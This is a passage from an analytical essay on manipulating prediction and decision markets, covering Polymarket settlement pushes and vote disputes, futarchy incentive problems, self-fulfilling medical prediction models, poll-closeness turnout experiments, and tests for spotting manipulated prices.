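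The test relies on profits rather than observed intent, so it may include people who were lucky or had other information, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge. The Binance records give the price, size and direction of each trade but not who placed it, so they can't show that the owners of these 821 accounts bought or sold the Bitcoin. The retail losses are not independent evidence, because traders on Polymarket win money only from each other. If researchers take out a group of large winners, the remaining traders must have lost as a group. The calculation does show that retail traders bore most of that loss and dealers largely escaped it. The 8.2 million leaves out Polymarket's fees and whatever the pushes cost on Binance.

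Ordinary contract buyers can lose even when nobody manipulates the price against them. In Dai and colleagues' model, Bitcoin dealers are suspicious of late purchases, as described earlier, so they raise the price less in response. Suppose an early sale has pushed Bitcoin down and an honest buyer then appears near the close. Without manipulators in the market, that purchase would return the price to its starting level, but the dealers' suspicion leaves it slightly below. In one numerical example, someone who pays 50 cents for a contract that pays if Bitcoin rises wins only 47% of the time. The difference goes partly to the manipulator and partly to the dealer who sold the contract, who profits without charging a visible fee.

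### What ended the pushes

Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract used the same kind of price reading but attracted little of this trading. The imbalance in its last ten seconds rose by about 7%, with no detectable effect on Bitcoin's price and no reversal. In the model, ordinary trading has more time to move the price away from its starting point during a longer contract, so a push of the same size changes the winner less often and Δ*q* is smaller on average.

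On 7 August 2026, Polymarket began settling the five-minute contract on an average price instead of single readings. From 14 August, the average covered 60 seconds. A push that lasts only the final ten seconds moves this average a sixth as much as it moves a single reading, so a trader has to spend far more to change the result.

Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before 7 August with the 79 days from 14 August. The extra imbalance in the last ten seconds fell from 30% to 13%, and it no longer moved Bitcoin's price. It was also no larger in close contests than in the others. The right-hand side of the table shows that late pushes stopped helping the underdog. In close contests, underdogs that got a late push did worse than usual, for reasons that aren't clear. The favourite's chance in those columns is measured 60 seconds before the close, because most of the average is already fixed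 by the last ten seconds.

Manipulators' profits also fell. The same test classed 921 accounts as manipulators before the change, when they made $7.4 million in manipulated periods. After the change, they made $8,000 in such periods. This fall alone is weak evidence, since any group picked for high profits in one period is likely to do worse in the next. It is more convincing because the pushes themselves also failed. Dai and colleagues looked for traders who had adapted by spreading their orders over the full minute, and found little sign of them.

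They suggest other remedies, such as limiting how many contracts one person can hold, which would reduce *N*, or taxing Bitcoin trades near the close, which would raise *c*. Some newer contracts already avoid relying on a single reading. Event contracts from CME Group, a large futures exchange, settle on an average over the last 30 seconds or minute. Nasdaq's yes-or-no options on its 100-share index settle on prices from the closing auction, which pools many people's orders.

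### Deciding the outcome by vote

A better average can't help when people have to judge whether an event happened. In March 2025, Polymarket had a $7 million contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump before April. Its price rose from 9 cents to a dollar between 24 and 25 March, and it settled as "yes" even though Ukraine had not officially agreed to the deal, as The Block reported.

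Polymarket let anyone propose a result by putting up a 750-dollar bond. If somebody disputed the proposal, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA voted on it. Several users claimed that one person with a very large holding had swung the vote to win a bet. Such a person would have had a strong incentive, because 100,000 contracts bought at 9 cents each cost 9,000 dollars and would be worth 100,000 dollars after a "yes" vote.

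Before the vote, Polymarket said it was too early to settle the contract. Afterwards it conceded that the result was not what users had expected, but it refused refunds because this "wasn't a market failure". It promised to work with UMA to prevent a repeat. At the end of March 2025, the payout stood and the accusation was unproven. The voters may have had no stake in the contract and read its terms more loosely than Polymarket did.

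Other traders could not have corrected the price, whatever the voters' motives. A trader who knew that Ukraine had not agreed and therefore sold at 50 cents lost 50 cents on each contract. The final price of a dollar was a perfect forecast of the vote, but it misled any reader who took it for news about Ukraine.

Letting the exchange make the final decision would not remove the problem. In 2024, Polymarket overruled a UMA vote on whether Trump's son Barron was involved in a cryptocurrency. A company with this power protects traders from a bought vote, but they then depend on the company's judgement, and anyone with a large stake has a reason to pressure it.

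### Betting on one's own conduct

George Santos reportedly bet against his own attendance at the State of the Union address. Someone who bets on his own attendance can move the chance almost to 0% or 100% by deciding whether to go, and he gives up only whatever the evening was worth to him. In August 2026, Boise State Public Radio reported that market operators had caught the trade, but it did not report any charge or fine.

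The report listed Santos's case with two others under insider trading: a special forces soldier who bet on the operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and a teleprompter operator who profited from President Trump's prepared remarks. It gave no legal outcome for those cases either. All three people knew something that other traders didn't, but only Santos bet on a choice that was his to make. The soldier and the operator moved prices towards outcomes that, as far as the report shows, their bets did not affect.

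Whether Santos manipulated the event depends on what he would have done without the bet. If he had already decided to stay at home, he was trading on private knowledge of his own plans, like the bank employee who has seen the unpublished losses. If he stayed at home to win the money, the bet changed the event. He could also have bet because he planned to stay at home, then kept to that plan because changing his mind would have cost him money.

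An exchange can avoid settling that question by keeping such people out. Kalshi bars political staff from betting on their own races and says it has blocked dozens of people who tried to trade on inside information. The ban covers both a staff member who has seen a private poll and one who bets on the opponent and then works less hard.

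## When the price decides what is done

In a decision market, somebody has promised to act on the price, so a trader can change the decision just by moving the price. By comparison, a campaign worker who bets against her own candidate has to do her job badly to change the result. Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999 and calls government based on them "futarchy".

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. She opens one market on whether the project will be on time if she hires A, and another on whether it will be on time if she hires B. When trading ends, she hires the developer with the higher price, and contracts on that developer pay 1 dollar if the project is on time. Nobody can find out how the other developer would have done, so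 she cancels the trades in that developer's market and refunds the money.

### Manipulation without a loss

Suppose A's contract trades at 50 cents and B's at 80. A trader knows that A has a 70% chance of finishing on time and B has an 80% chance. If he only buys A, up to 70 cents, the manager hires B and refunds his money, so he earns nothing for correcting a 20-point error. If he also sells B until its price falls to 69 cents, the manager hires A and refunds his trades in B. His contracts on A are then worth more on average than he paid, but her project has a 70% chance of finishing on time instead of 80%.

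If each market uses the quadratic version of Hanson's design, with 1,000 dollars for each point of score, the trader expects to gain 80 dollars on A. Pushing B from 80 cents to 69 would cost him an expected 24 dollars in an ordinary market, but here it costs nothing. The profit he expects from the market is enough of a motive, even if he has no advertising budget or bet elsewhere and doesn't care who gets the job.

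Hanson's argument that a manipulator's losses attract people who correct the price does not work well here. A second trader who raises B from 69 to 69.5 cents gains nothing, because A still gets the job and the manager refunds her. She profits only if she raises B above 70 cents, so that the manager hires B. The first trader's sales of B then count, and he expects to lose 24 dollars on them, so he is safe only if he trades last.

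### Why choosing the highest price breaks the incentives

Othman and Sandholm (2010) were the first to analyse this problem formally. They studied an expert who knows that the decision-maker will take the option with the best forecast, as the intensive care unit did earlier. They found that payments can lead a single expert to reveal honestly which option is best. But Chen and colleagues report that Othman and Sandholm also showed that, when decisions are made this way, no scoring rule can make honesty the best strategy for traders in a decision market, even for those who consider only their current trade.

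Chen and colleagues extended the result to every decision rule that can give an option no chance of being chosen. Suppose the manager is certain to hire B. Two traders agree about B, but one thinks A has a 40% chance of finishing on time and the other thinks 70%. Only B's result affects the payment, so any given report has the same expected payment for both traders. No payment rule can make 40% the best report for one and 70% the best for the other.

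### Giving every option a chance

Their repair has two parts. The manager chooses by a lottery in which every option has some chance, and she divides each payment by the probability of the option she took. If she hires A with probability *d<sub>A</sub>* and B with probability *d<sub>B</sub>*, and a trader's ordinary expected payments would be *s<sub>A</sub>* and *s<sub>B</sub>*, he now expects

$$d_A\cdot\frac{s_A}{d_A}+d_B\cdot\frac{s_B}{d_B}=s_A+s_B$$

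This is what he would expect if both developers did the project and both markets paid. He can still change the lottery's odds by moving prices, but the odds no longer affect his expected payment. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compares the manager to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. Students will prepare for every question if she might grade any of them and gives more weight to those she rarely grades.

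Suppose the manager hires the developer with the higher price 95% of the time and the developer with the lower price 5% of the time. She multiplies payments on the developer with the lower price by 20. The table shows what the trader in the example expects to earn.

| What the trader does | Higher price always wins | Higher price wins 95% of the time, with weighted payments |
|---|---|---|
| Raises A to 70 cents, leaves B at 80 | $0 | $80 |
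| Raises A to 70 cents, pushes B down to 69 | $80 | $56 |

Under the lottery, he earns 24 dollars more by being honest. But the lottery sometimes requires the manager to hire the developer she believes is worse, which lowers the project's chance of finishing on time from 80% to 79.5%. That reduction is small, but a hospital could not accept a 5% chance of giving a treatment that traders expect to kill the patient.

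Multiplying the payments also increases what the trader and the manager can lose. A trader who moves A from 50 cents to 70 normally wins 320 dollars if the project is on time and loses 480 if it is late. Multiplied by 20, those amounts become 6,400 and 9,600 dollars. The trader has to be able to cover the larger loss, even though 95% of the time the manager hires B and his trade in A pays nothing. Chen and colleagues assume that traders care only about expected profit, but a more cautious trader might stay away. The manager has to budget for the 6,400 dollars. If she wants to take the worse option only 1% of the time, she needs 32,000, and her possible loss grows without limit as that chance approaches zero.

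Ordinary contracts don't suit the scheme well because they would need variable payouts or large upfront payments. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) presents a version that uses tradable contracts and has the same expected payoffs, though the spread of actual payoffs may differ.

Making the manager keep her promise is harder. Once trading ends, she knows that B is better and would prefer to hire B for certain. Chen and colleagues admit that risking the slower developer is "simply not credible behavior". If traders expect her to ignore the lottery, they again have a reason to lie.

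Their 2014 article considers asking a single expert to recommend an option, which needs no lottery. For example, an expert who receives a bonus if the project is on time has a reason to recommend B. But the manager then gives up the market's ability to combine what many people know.

### Whether traders use the opportunity

In *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017) tested these incentives on workers recruited online. Each round had two urns of 100 balls, each containing either 32 or 68 black balls. The goal was for a computer to draw a black ball, and participants traded contracts on both urns through Hanson's logarithmic market maker.

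The conditions favoured manipulation. Participants knew exactly how many black balls each urn contained, and the screen showed them the expected payout in each market. A test on the rules had excluded nearly half of the applicants. Manipulation paid about five times as much as honesty on average, though participants earned only about $2.50 in total.

In the first experiment, 398 people each traded alone for eight rounds. The computer used a different rule in each of four groups.

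| How the computer chose an urn | Traders | Worse urn ended with the higher price | Computer drew from the worse urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew from both | 67 | 17.4% | – |
| Chose at random | 85 | 18.9% | 50.0% |
| Was more likely to choose the higher price | 134 | 21.5% | 40.2% |
| Always chose the higher price | 112 | 21.8% | 21.8% |

Some lone traders did take the opportunity to lie. In rounds where a trader could gain by lying, the combined error in the two prices was about 33 points when the computer drew from both urns, and about 6 points larger under the rules that used prices. In the other rounds, the rules made no significant difference. But even when nobody could gain by lying, the worse urn had the higher price in 17% to 19% of cases, so ordinary mistakes put the wrong urn ahead more often than manipulation did.

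Teschner and colleagues conclude that a decision-maker should simply follow the higher price, because the lottery caused more bad choices than it prevented. But they did not fully test the repair. They describe the chosen market as paying according to the ball drawn, and mention no weighting by the inverse of the probability of choosing that urn. The error rates also imply that their lottery followed the higher price only about two thirds of the time. If it had done so 95% of the time, and honest trading had cut the share of misleading prices to 18.9%, the computer would still have drawn from the worse urn about 22% of the time. This is no better than always following the price, because lone traders manipulated too little for the repair to help much.

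In the second experiment, 186 people traded in pairs, knowing that they had a partner. Prices were no less accurate when the computer always followed them than when it chose at random. Teschner and colleagues say the second trader eliminated manipulation, which makes sense if each trader feared that the other would reverse a false price, but the estimate is too imprecise to establish this. Following the price changed the combined error by an estimated −0.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −10 to 9. The same comparison among lone traders gives an increase of about 8 points, so the second experiment can't rule out an equally large effect.

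Habit may explain some of the honesty. Teschner and colleagues knew how to manipulate the market, but even they were tempted to trade honestly when they tried it. They expect an open market to be more likely to attract someone who knows both the subject and how to manipulate prices. They also describe manipulation outside the laboratory, on the American Civics Exchange, which gave cash prizes for trading on political outcomes and froze its prices once a month to decide the winners. In the first month, traders manipulated prices just before the deadline, when nobody had time to respond. The exchange then switched to a random, unannounced closing time.

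### Whether an honest conditional price measures the effect

A decision market can also mislead when nobody manipulates it. The manager wants to know what would happen if she hired A, but the price estimates what will happen in the cases where she does hire A, and those cases may be unusual.

The blogger Dynomight made this argument in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022) and returned to it in 2025. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* describes hypothetical markets on Tesla's share price, one conditional on the board firing Elon Musk and one on its keeping him. Suppose traders think a new chief executive would do slightly better, but have heard a rumour that the board's chair wants to ruin Musk. If she fires him, the rumour is probably true, and she may go on to damage the company. The price conditional on firing him is therefore low, even though firing him would itself help. A 2015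 post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, made a similar point, and Hanson's slides for a 2002 talk, *Conditional Markets*, already listed "decision selection bias" as a potential problem.

The problem can remain even if the board promises to follow the prices, which prevents its private motives from having any influence. Dynomight shows this with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. The organiser will flip the coin with the higher price, pay 1 dollar per contract on that coin if it lands heads, and refund bets on the other. If traders will learn which way B lands before the market closes, a buyer of B receives a dollar if it always lands heads and a refund if it always lands tails. B is therefore worth buying at any price below a dollar, even though A is more likely to land heads given what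 anyone knows so far.

Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market, and traders did price B far above A. But after the organiser revealed the truth a day before the close, the final prices were right. Dynomight then proposed a version in which, each day, the market has a 1 in 30 chance of closing at once and an equal chance of revealing what B is. The close is then as likely to come before the news as after it, and a buyer breaks even at the price *U* for which

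$$\tfrac12(0.59-U)+\tfrac12\cdot 0.59\,(1-U)=0$$

This gives a price of about 74 cents. If the market closes first, the organiser flips B, and this mistake lowers the chance of heads by one percentage point. But a trick coin with only a 45% chance of being the heads coin would trade at 62 cents, still above A, and flipping it would lower the chance of heads by 15 points.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agreed that both coin markets produce badly biased prices. He blamed the order of events, because traders set a price, then information arrives, and then someone decides. His remedy is to prevent information from arriving between the pricing and the decision. People who know what the decision-maker knows should be free to trade, and the decision-maker should announce the decision just before making it. If the timing is uncertain, each possible moment should have its own market with coin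 A, coin B and waiting as the three options.

Dynomight and Hanson still disagree, but more narrowly. Dynomight claims that conditional prices do not, in general, measure effects, and that no payout formula can fix this if the market cancels bets whenever the final price is too low. The proof resembles Chen and colleagues' argument about the developer the manager never hires, and a lottery avoids both problems. Hanson claims that a well-run market can avoid the bias without always using a lottery. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he constructs a case in which the prices favour keeping a chief executive the company should dismiss, but he considers such reversals rare. In January 2026 he added that the blogger Scott Alexander believed he had a solution.

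Hanson also suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes a market has approved, since cancelling a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. This should give sound estimates of what happens without a change. But nobody would try the changes the market rejects, so by Chen and colleagues' theorem some traders would still have a reason to lie about them.

A reader who commented on Dynomight's 2025 post thought that overpaying for an option makes sense only while the option is unlikely to win, so the market might still choose the best one. This argument holds if no news can arrive before the decision, but not in the version with a random close. The same reader suspected that a rich manipulator would be harder to beat than in an ordinary prediction market. Bets on rejected options never pay out, so better-informed traders can't gradually take the manipulator's money.

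Cryptocurrency projects risk manipulation when they decide on a proposal by comparing market prices for what their token would be worth if it passed or failed. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways a proposer can push the "pass" price above the "fail" price without adding matching value, and concludes that a robust version of futarchy still needs human reviewers.

The remedies for manipulation and selection bias can also conflict. Hanson wants the moment of decision clearly announced so that traders don't have to worry about later news, but a manipulator then knows when to make the last trade. The American Civics Exchange removes that advantage by closing at a random time. However, Dynomight's second coin market also closes at random, and its price is biased because news may arrive before the close. Closing at a random moment within a window of a few minutes could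 address both problems if important news is unlikely in that time.

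## Measuring how far a published forecast changes the event

A manager who promises to hire the developer with the higher price has decided in advance how the price will affect her choice. Voters, depositors and doctors make no such promise, so finding out how much forecasts affect them requires measuring the slope of the response function. At a slope of 0 the forecast has no influence, and at a slope of 1 the event's probability changes by as much as the forecast does.

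### Why a good record does not settle the question

Suppose a forecaster says 80% on 100 occasions, and 80 of the events happen. She is well calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as she says they will. The events may have had an 80% chance whatever she published, or her readers may have made the forecasts come true, so that only 30 of the events would have happened if she had said 30%. The record would be the same in both cases, so another thousand forecasts of 80% would not show which is true.

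Comparing a forecaster's high forecasts with her low ones doesn't show how much she influences events. If events happen 90% of the time when she says 90% and 70% of the time when she says 70%, her forecasts may be driving the events, or she may simply have had stronger evidence for the 90% forecasts. Measuring her influence requires comparing forecasts that differ for a reason unrelated to the events.

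### An accurate model that harms patients

Doctors face this problem when they choose treatments according to a predicted outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Accurate Prediction Models Yield Harmful Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* that a model can harm a group of patients once doctors start using it, yet still be as good as before at distinguishing patients who do well from those who do badly.

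Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain cancer, and a year later 50% of the patients with fast-growing tumours and 60% of those with slow-growing tumours are alive. A model learns these rates from the hospital's records. Doctors then stop giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours, whose predicted survival is lower, to spare them a gruelling treatment. But radiotherapy was helping those patients a great deal, and without it only 20% of them survive the year.

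A standard way to grade such a model is to pair survivors with patients who died and count how often the model predicted a better outcome for the survivor, with ties counting as half. If equal numbers of patients have fast-growing and slow-growing tumours, the model scores 55% before the doctors use it and 71% afterwards. The score rises because 30 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die, and the model had predicted a worse outcome for patients with those tumours.

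Checking the model's calibration would expose the change at first, since the model predicted 50% survival and only 20% survived. But if the hospital retrains the model on its new records, the model will predict 20%, the doctors will keep withholding treatment, and 20% will survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for their decisions, because using it cannot have changed the survival rate among patients given the same prediction. The retrained model is an example, because it leaves in place a mistake the hospital was already making. To discover the mistake, the hospital would have to treat a random selection of the patients predicted to do poorly.

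### Varying what readers see

A forecaster can measure her own influence with a similar experiment. Each time she believes the chance of an event is 80%, she tosses a coin to decide whether to publish 90% or 70%. Her evidence is the same on average in both groups, so any lasting difference in how often the events happen must come from what she published.

The number of events she needs in each group is roughly

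$$n = 7.85\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the chances of the event after the two forecasts. The factor 7.85 gives her an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, while limiting the risk of a false alarm to 5% if there is none.

| Slope of the response | Chance after publishing 70% | Chance after publishing 80% | Chance after publishing 90% | Events needed in each group |
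|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% | No difference to find |
| 0.1 | 79% | 80% | 81% | About 6,300 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 80% | 85% | About 250 |
| 1 | 70% | 80% | 90% | About 59 |

Her ordinary record contains only the column for 80%, which is the same in every row. The last column rises steeply because halving the difference between the groups roughly quadruples the number of events she needs. Someone who forecasts the weather or hospital admissions might collect 12,600 cases, but presidential elections are too rare to provide that many.

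Another way to run the test is to publish some forecasts and withhold others. The scheme described earlier, in which a newspaper seals one forecast in a hundred, would produce the data as a by-product. Suppose events that the editor puts at 80% happen 80% of the time when he prints the forecast and 60% of the time when he seals it. He would need about 48 sealed forecasts to detect that difference, or about 4,800 forecasts in all. This test measures the effect of publishing a forecast compared with publishing nothing. That effect may be small if readers had already guessed the number, even if a different number would have affected them strongly.

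### What the experiment costs

In the coin-toss experiment, the forecaster publishes numbers that she doesn't believe. Under the quadratic score, publishing a number 10 points from her belief lowers her expected score by 0.02 per forecast if the forecast doesn't affect the event, a small loss compared with the 0.68 she expects from an honest forecast of 80%. The harm to her readers may be much greater. If the events are bank runs and the slope is 1, publishing 90% for 59 banks causes about six more runs than publishing 80% would. Publishing 70% for the other 59 prevents about as many, but the extra runs still harm depositors in the first group.

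A short experiment is therefore enough to measure an influence strong enough to do damage, while a weak influence needs a long one. A forecaster could stop early if a difference appeared, provided her calculation allowed for checking the results along the way. If she tells readers that her numbers are 10 points off in a random direction, they may trust her forecasts less, and she will measure a weaker response than her usual forecasts produce. If she keeps it secret, she is deceiving people who rely on her.

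Researchers can avoid making false statements by varying which true information people see or by using the timing of a forecast's release. Most of the evidence on voters comes from such experiments. These experiments usually measure how individuals behave rather than how often an event happens, so their results apply less directly to forecasts of who will win.

### The power to steer people

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) proposed a general measure of this kind of influence in *Performative Power*. They were concerned with online platforms, which use predictions about people to decide what those people see. In simplified notation, a platform's performative power is

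$$P=\max_{a}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\bigl[d(z_i,\,z_i(a))\bigr]$$

Here *z<sub>i</sub>* is what person *i* does now, *z<sub>i</sub>*(*a*) is what the same person would do if the platform took action *a*, and *d* is the distance between them. The formula averages this distance over all *n* people and takes the largest average that any action produces. An experiment that tries one action gives a lower limit on this value, so estimating it doesn't require a model of the whole market.

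Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) ran such an experiment on search engines in *An Engine Not a Camera*. They built a browser extension that randomly reordered search results for the people who installed it, and used tens of thousands of clicks to estimate how much web traffic a search engine can redirect by changing the order. Search results suit this method because each person makes many searches and usually clicks within seconds.

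For a published election forecast, the action would be showing a different number, and the distance would be whether a person votes differently. But the measure counts every change as positive, so changes that favour opposing candidates don't cancel out. If a forecast brings out an extra 1% of each candidate's supporters, it changes many people's behaviour, but a tied race stays tied. High performative power therefore doesn't imply a steep response function, and election researchers also have to ask which candidate's supporters respond.

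### What voters do when they hear that a race is close

Turnout tends to be higher in close elections, but this alone does not show that forecasts increase turnout. Important contests may be closer and more interesting, and parties spend more on advertising and canvassing when they might lose. Researchers have tried to isolate the effect of hearing that a race is close.

In November 2010, two candidates for the Massachusetts House of Representatives received 6,587 votes each, and the state held a new election the following May. Enos and Fowler (2014), in *Pivotality and Turnout*, used this rare tie for an experiment in which volunteers telephoned voters in the last three days before the new election. The callers reminded everyone of the date, but told only half of the voters about the tie and the high chance that their vote would matter. In the version of the study in Fowler's thesis, turnout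 was 0.6 percentage points higher among voters assigned to hear about the tie, with a standard error of 0.9. The new election was also close, with a margin of 56 votes, but only 20% of the district's residents voted.

This is weaker evidence of no effect than it looks. Of the 11,361 voters in the comparison, only 936 spoke to a caller, so even a large effect on them would hardly show in the total. Among the 936, the estimated effect was 1.2 points with a standard error of 2.9, which is compatible with a fall of about 4 points or a rise of about 7. In a separate survey, 41% of respondents already knew about the tie. The one clearly positive result was a rise of 18.5 points among frequent voters who hadn't known about the election, but it came from 139 people.

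*One in a Million* (Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017) reports a larger experiment that also measured voters' beliefs. Before the 2010 elections for governor in 13 American states, the researchers showed each voter, at random, either the real poll with the narrowest margin or the one with the widest. Voters who saw the closer poll lowered their prediction of the margin by 2.8 points on average. They also raised, by 2.5 points, their estimate of the chance that fewer than 100 votes would decide the race. The typical voter had already put that chance at 10%, far above the historical rate. These changes in belief had no detectable effect on whether people voted.

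In a 2014 experiment, researchers mailed postcards reporting either a close poll or a less close one to about 125,000 people in seven states. Turnout was 53.8% among those sent the close poll and 53.5% among those sent the less close one, and the estimates ruled out an effect of more than 0.8 percentage points. The experiment did not measure beliefs about how close the race was, and some people presumably threw the cards away unread.

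### A larger effect in Switzerland

Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout*, found a clearer response. The canton of Geneva records how many ballots arrive each day, nearly all by post. For 52 national referendum days, Bursztyn and colleagues compared how many ballots arrived before and after the last national poll was released, usually 11 days before the vote.

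The measure of closeness was the share of people supporting the losing side in the poll. When that share was 7.65 points higher, a typical difference between polls, turnout among people who had not yet voted was about 0.4 points higher on each of the next three days, or 1.2 points in total. Before a poll's release, turnout did not differ according to how close the poll would be. Political advertising also increased after a close poll, but only on the third day, too late to explain the initial rise in turnout. There is weaker evidence that close polls brought out additional voters rather than just making people vote earlier, although turnout seemed to stay higher until voting ended.

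A second comparison used the arrival of national polls in 1998. Before then, people could judge how close a referendum would be mainly by asking around, which works badly in a town whose politics differ from the country's. In those towns, turnout rose by only 0.7 points when the national result was closer by a typical amount, compared with 1.7 points in more representative towns. Once polls existed, the increase was about 2.6 points in both kinds of town. This suggests that people had wanted to know how close the vote was but had no good way to find out.

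The apparent conflict between these findings and the American ones may be mostly a matter of scale. The two kinds of poll on the 2014 postcards had average margins of 0.3 and 7.7 points, so the losing side's share differed by 3.7 points. At the Swiss rate, that difference should raise turnout by about 0.6 points, and Gerber and colleagues could not rule out an effect of up to 0.8 points.

Bursztyn and colleagues suggest another reason for the difference. Voters in an experiment also hear about the race elsewhere, so by election day the two groups may believe much the same thing. Gerber and colleagues partly answer this point, since they found that voting intentions did not change immediately after people saw the polls either. But a poll that reaches a whole country can also start conversations and prompt parties to campaign harder. Measuring whether a forecast changed an election requires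 including those effects, even though a study of how one voter thinks has to exclude them. The Swiss design therefore comes closer to the right question.

### Which side responds

Higher turnout changes the result only if it favours one side. Bursztyn and colleagues used party vote shares to estimate how much of each town supported the side trailing in the poll. Their coefficients imply that when a poll was closer by the typical amount, the increase in turnout was about a quarter of a point larger in a town with 20 points more support for the trailing side than in other towns, and the town gave that side about 1.3 points more of the vote. In their simulations, three referendums would have gone the other way if the polls had shown only average closeness, and four others if every poll had been closer by the typical amount.

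The simulations are weaker evidence than the Geneva result because they don't use the day on which a poll appeared. People may follow their party's advice more faithfully in close referendums regardless of the polls, which would produce the same pattern. Supporters of the trailing side also don't respond most in every setting. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a field experiment in South Africa by Orkin (2020) that found a bandwagon effect instead.

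A forecast might also change whom people vote for. Gerber and colleagues describe an experiment by Ansolabehere and Iyengar (1994) in which about 400 voters saw one of two polls. Seeing the closer poll didn't change whether they intended to vote, but which poll they saw did affect which candidate they preferred. Studies of turnout don't measure this effect, which the Berlin party in the earlier example probably had in mind.

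### What happens when the forecast is a probability

Market prices estimate a candidate's chance of winning, while polls estimate shares of the vote, so the two numbers can differ widely. If the final vote share typically differs from the expected share by 3 points, a candidate expected to get 52% of the vote has about a 75% chance of winning, and one expected to get 55% has about a 95% chance.

*Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) reports experiments in which probability forecasts made people more certain of the result, confused many of them and lowered turnout. A web page about the research, also called *Projecting confidence*, describes one experiment in which people judged a hypothetical race. They were much more certain that one candidate would win after seeing a probability than after seeing the equivalent vote share with its margin of error.

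The evidence on turnout is less direct. According to a Pew Research Center summary, very high or low probabilities reduced voting in a "behavioral economic game", where the stakes and the decision differ from those of a real election. Hillary Clinton said after losing in 2016 that people had apologised to her for not voting because they thought she didn't need them. But *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper*, a post about the research, acknowledges that the work can't show whether forecasts decided that election.

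### What carries over to prices on television

The Swiss estimate gives a rough idea of how a televised price might affect an election. Suppose a candidate's backers push her price from 40 cents to 50, and the broadcaster shows it long enough for viewers to believe it. If viewers interpret the price correctly and the typical error is again 3 points, they will raise their estimate of her vote share from 49.2% to 50%. At the Swiss rate, that would increase turnout by 0.12 points. If 60% of eligible people normally vote and every extra voter supports her, her chance of winning rises from 40% to about 41.3%, a slope of 0.13. If only two thirds of the extra voters support her, the slope is about 0.04.

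The effect could be much larger if viewers misread the price. If they mistake 40 cents for 40% of the vote, the same push looks like a 10-point rise to a tie. The same calculation then adds about 1.6 points of turnout, and her chance of winning rises to about 46% even if only two thirds of the extra voters support her. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how viewers convert prices into expectations about votes. But it suggests that a broadcaster's explanation of the price may matter as much as the size of the push.

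Gerber and colleagues found that voters revise their beliefs when they see new numbers, and this probably holds for televised prices too. Coverage probably matters for prices as well, since close Swiss polls raised turnout more in cantons whose newspapers reported on them more. The size of the effect is less certain to carry over. Switzerland's public broadcaster sponsored the polls, so voters may trust them more than a betting price that rivals call rigged. Swiss voters also had a ballot at home that they could post the same day, whereas an American who sees a price in early October may have weeks to forget it before voting. A poll also stands until the next one appears, but other traders may reverse a false price before many people have seen it.

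*When Predictions Become News* concludes from much of the same evidence that effects on voters are probably small and matter mainly in very close elections. Its author discloses consulting income from an investor in Kalshi. The essay recommends that broadcasters report only busy markets, and that exchanges give them prices averaged over time instead of the last trade price. With averaging, a manipulator would have to hold a false price for longer before it had much effect on the price viewers saw.

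A broadcaster could measure the effect directly by showing the price in some randomly chosen regions and not in others. With turnout near 50%, detecting a 1.2-point difference would take about 27,000 voters in each group, and detecting 0.3 points would take about 440,000. These figures assume voters respond independently, but neighbours talk to each other and campaigns react to coverage, so the broadcaster would need many separate regions as well as many voters. It could measure the effect on turnout in a single election, without showing anyone a false number.

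## Telling a manipulated price from an informed one

A broadcaster that shows market prices has to decide what to do when one jumps from 40 cents to 50 for no obvious reason. The buyers may have good information, or they may want viewers to see a higher number. The broadcaster can check the price before and after the jump, the trades, and other forecasts of the same event. If the exchange records its trades on a public blockchain, the broadcaster can also see what each account bought. It has to infer the traders' motives from patterns that manipulators should produce more often than honest traders.

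### Waiting for the price to return

The simplest test is to wait and see whether other traders reverse the move, since they have a reason to if the new price is false. On 23 October 2012, a large order for Mitt Romney contracts on the exchange Intrade raised their price from just under 41 cents to nearly 49. According to *When Predictions Become News*, the price quickly fell back, and nobody has confirmed who placed the order.

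This test assumes that other traders know better than the person who moved the price and have the money to act on it. It misses a manipulated price that they don't correct, and in many of the Manifold markets they left prices uncorrected for weeks. It also flags innocent trades, because a buyer in a hurry uses up the lowest offers and pushes the price up, and it falls back when new sellers arrive, whatever the buyer knew. Boise State Public Radio reported Kalshi's claim that a trader put more than a million dollars into Spencer Pratt's contracts for the Los Angeles mayoral primary and moved the odds for only nine seconds. If so, the market absorbed the purchase well, but the trader may have wanted to mislead voters or simply expected Pratt to win.

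### How far an honest price should move

Another test adds up all of a price's movements. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) start from the fact that people who revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule must, on average, become more certain as their beliefs move. For a yes-or-no event,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-p_{t-1})^2\right]=p_0(1-p_0)-\mathbb{E}\left[p_T(1-p_T)\right]$$

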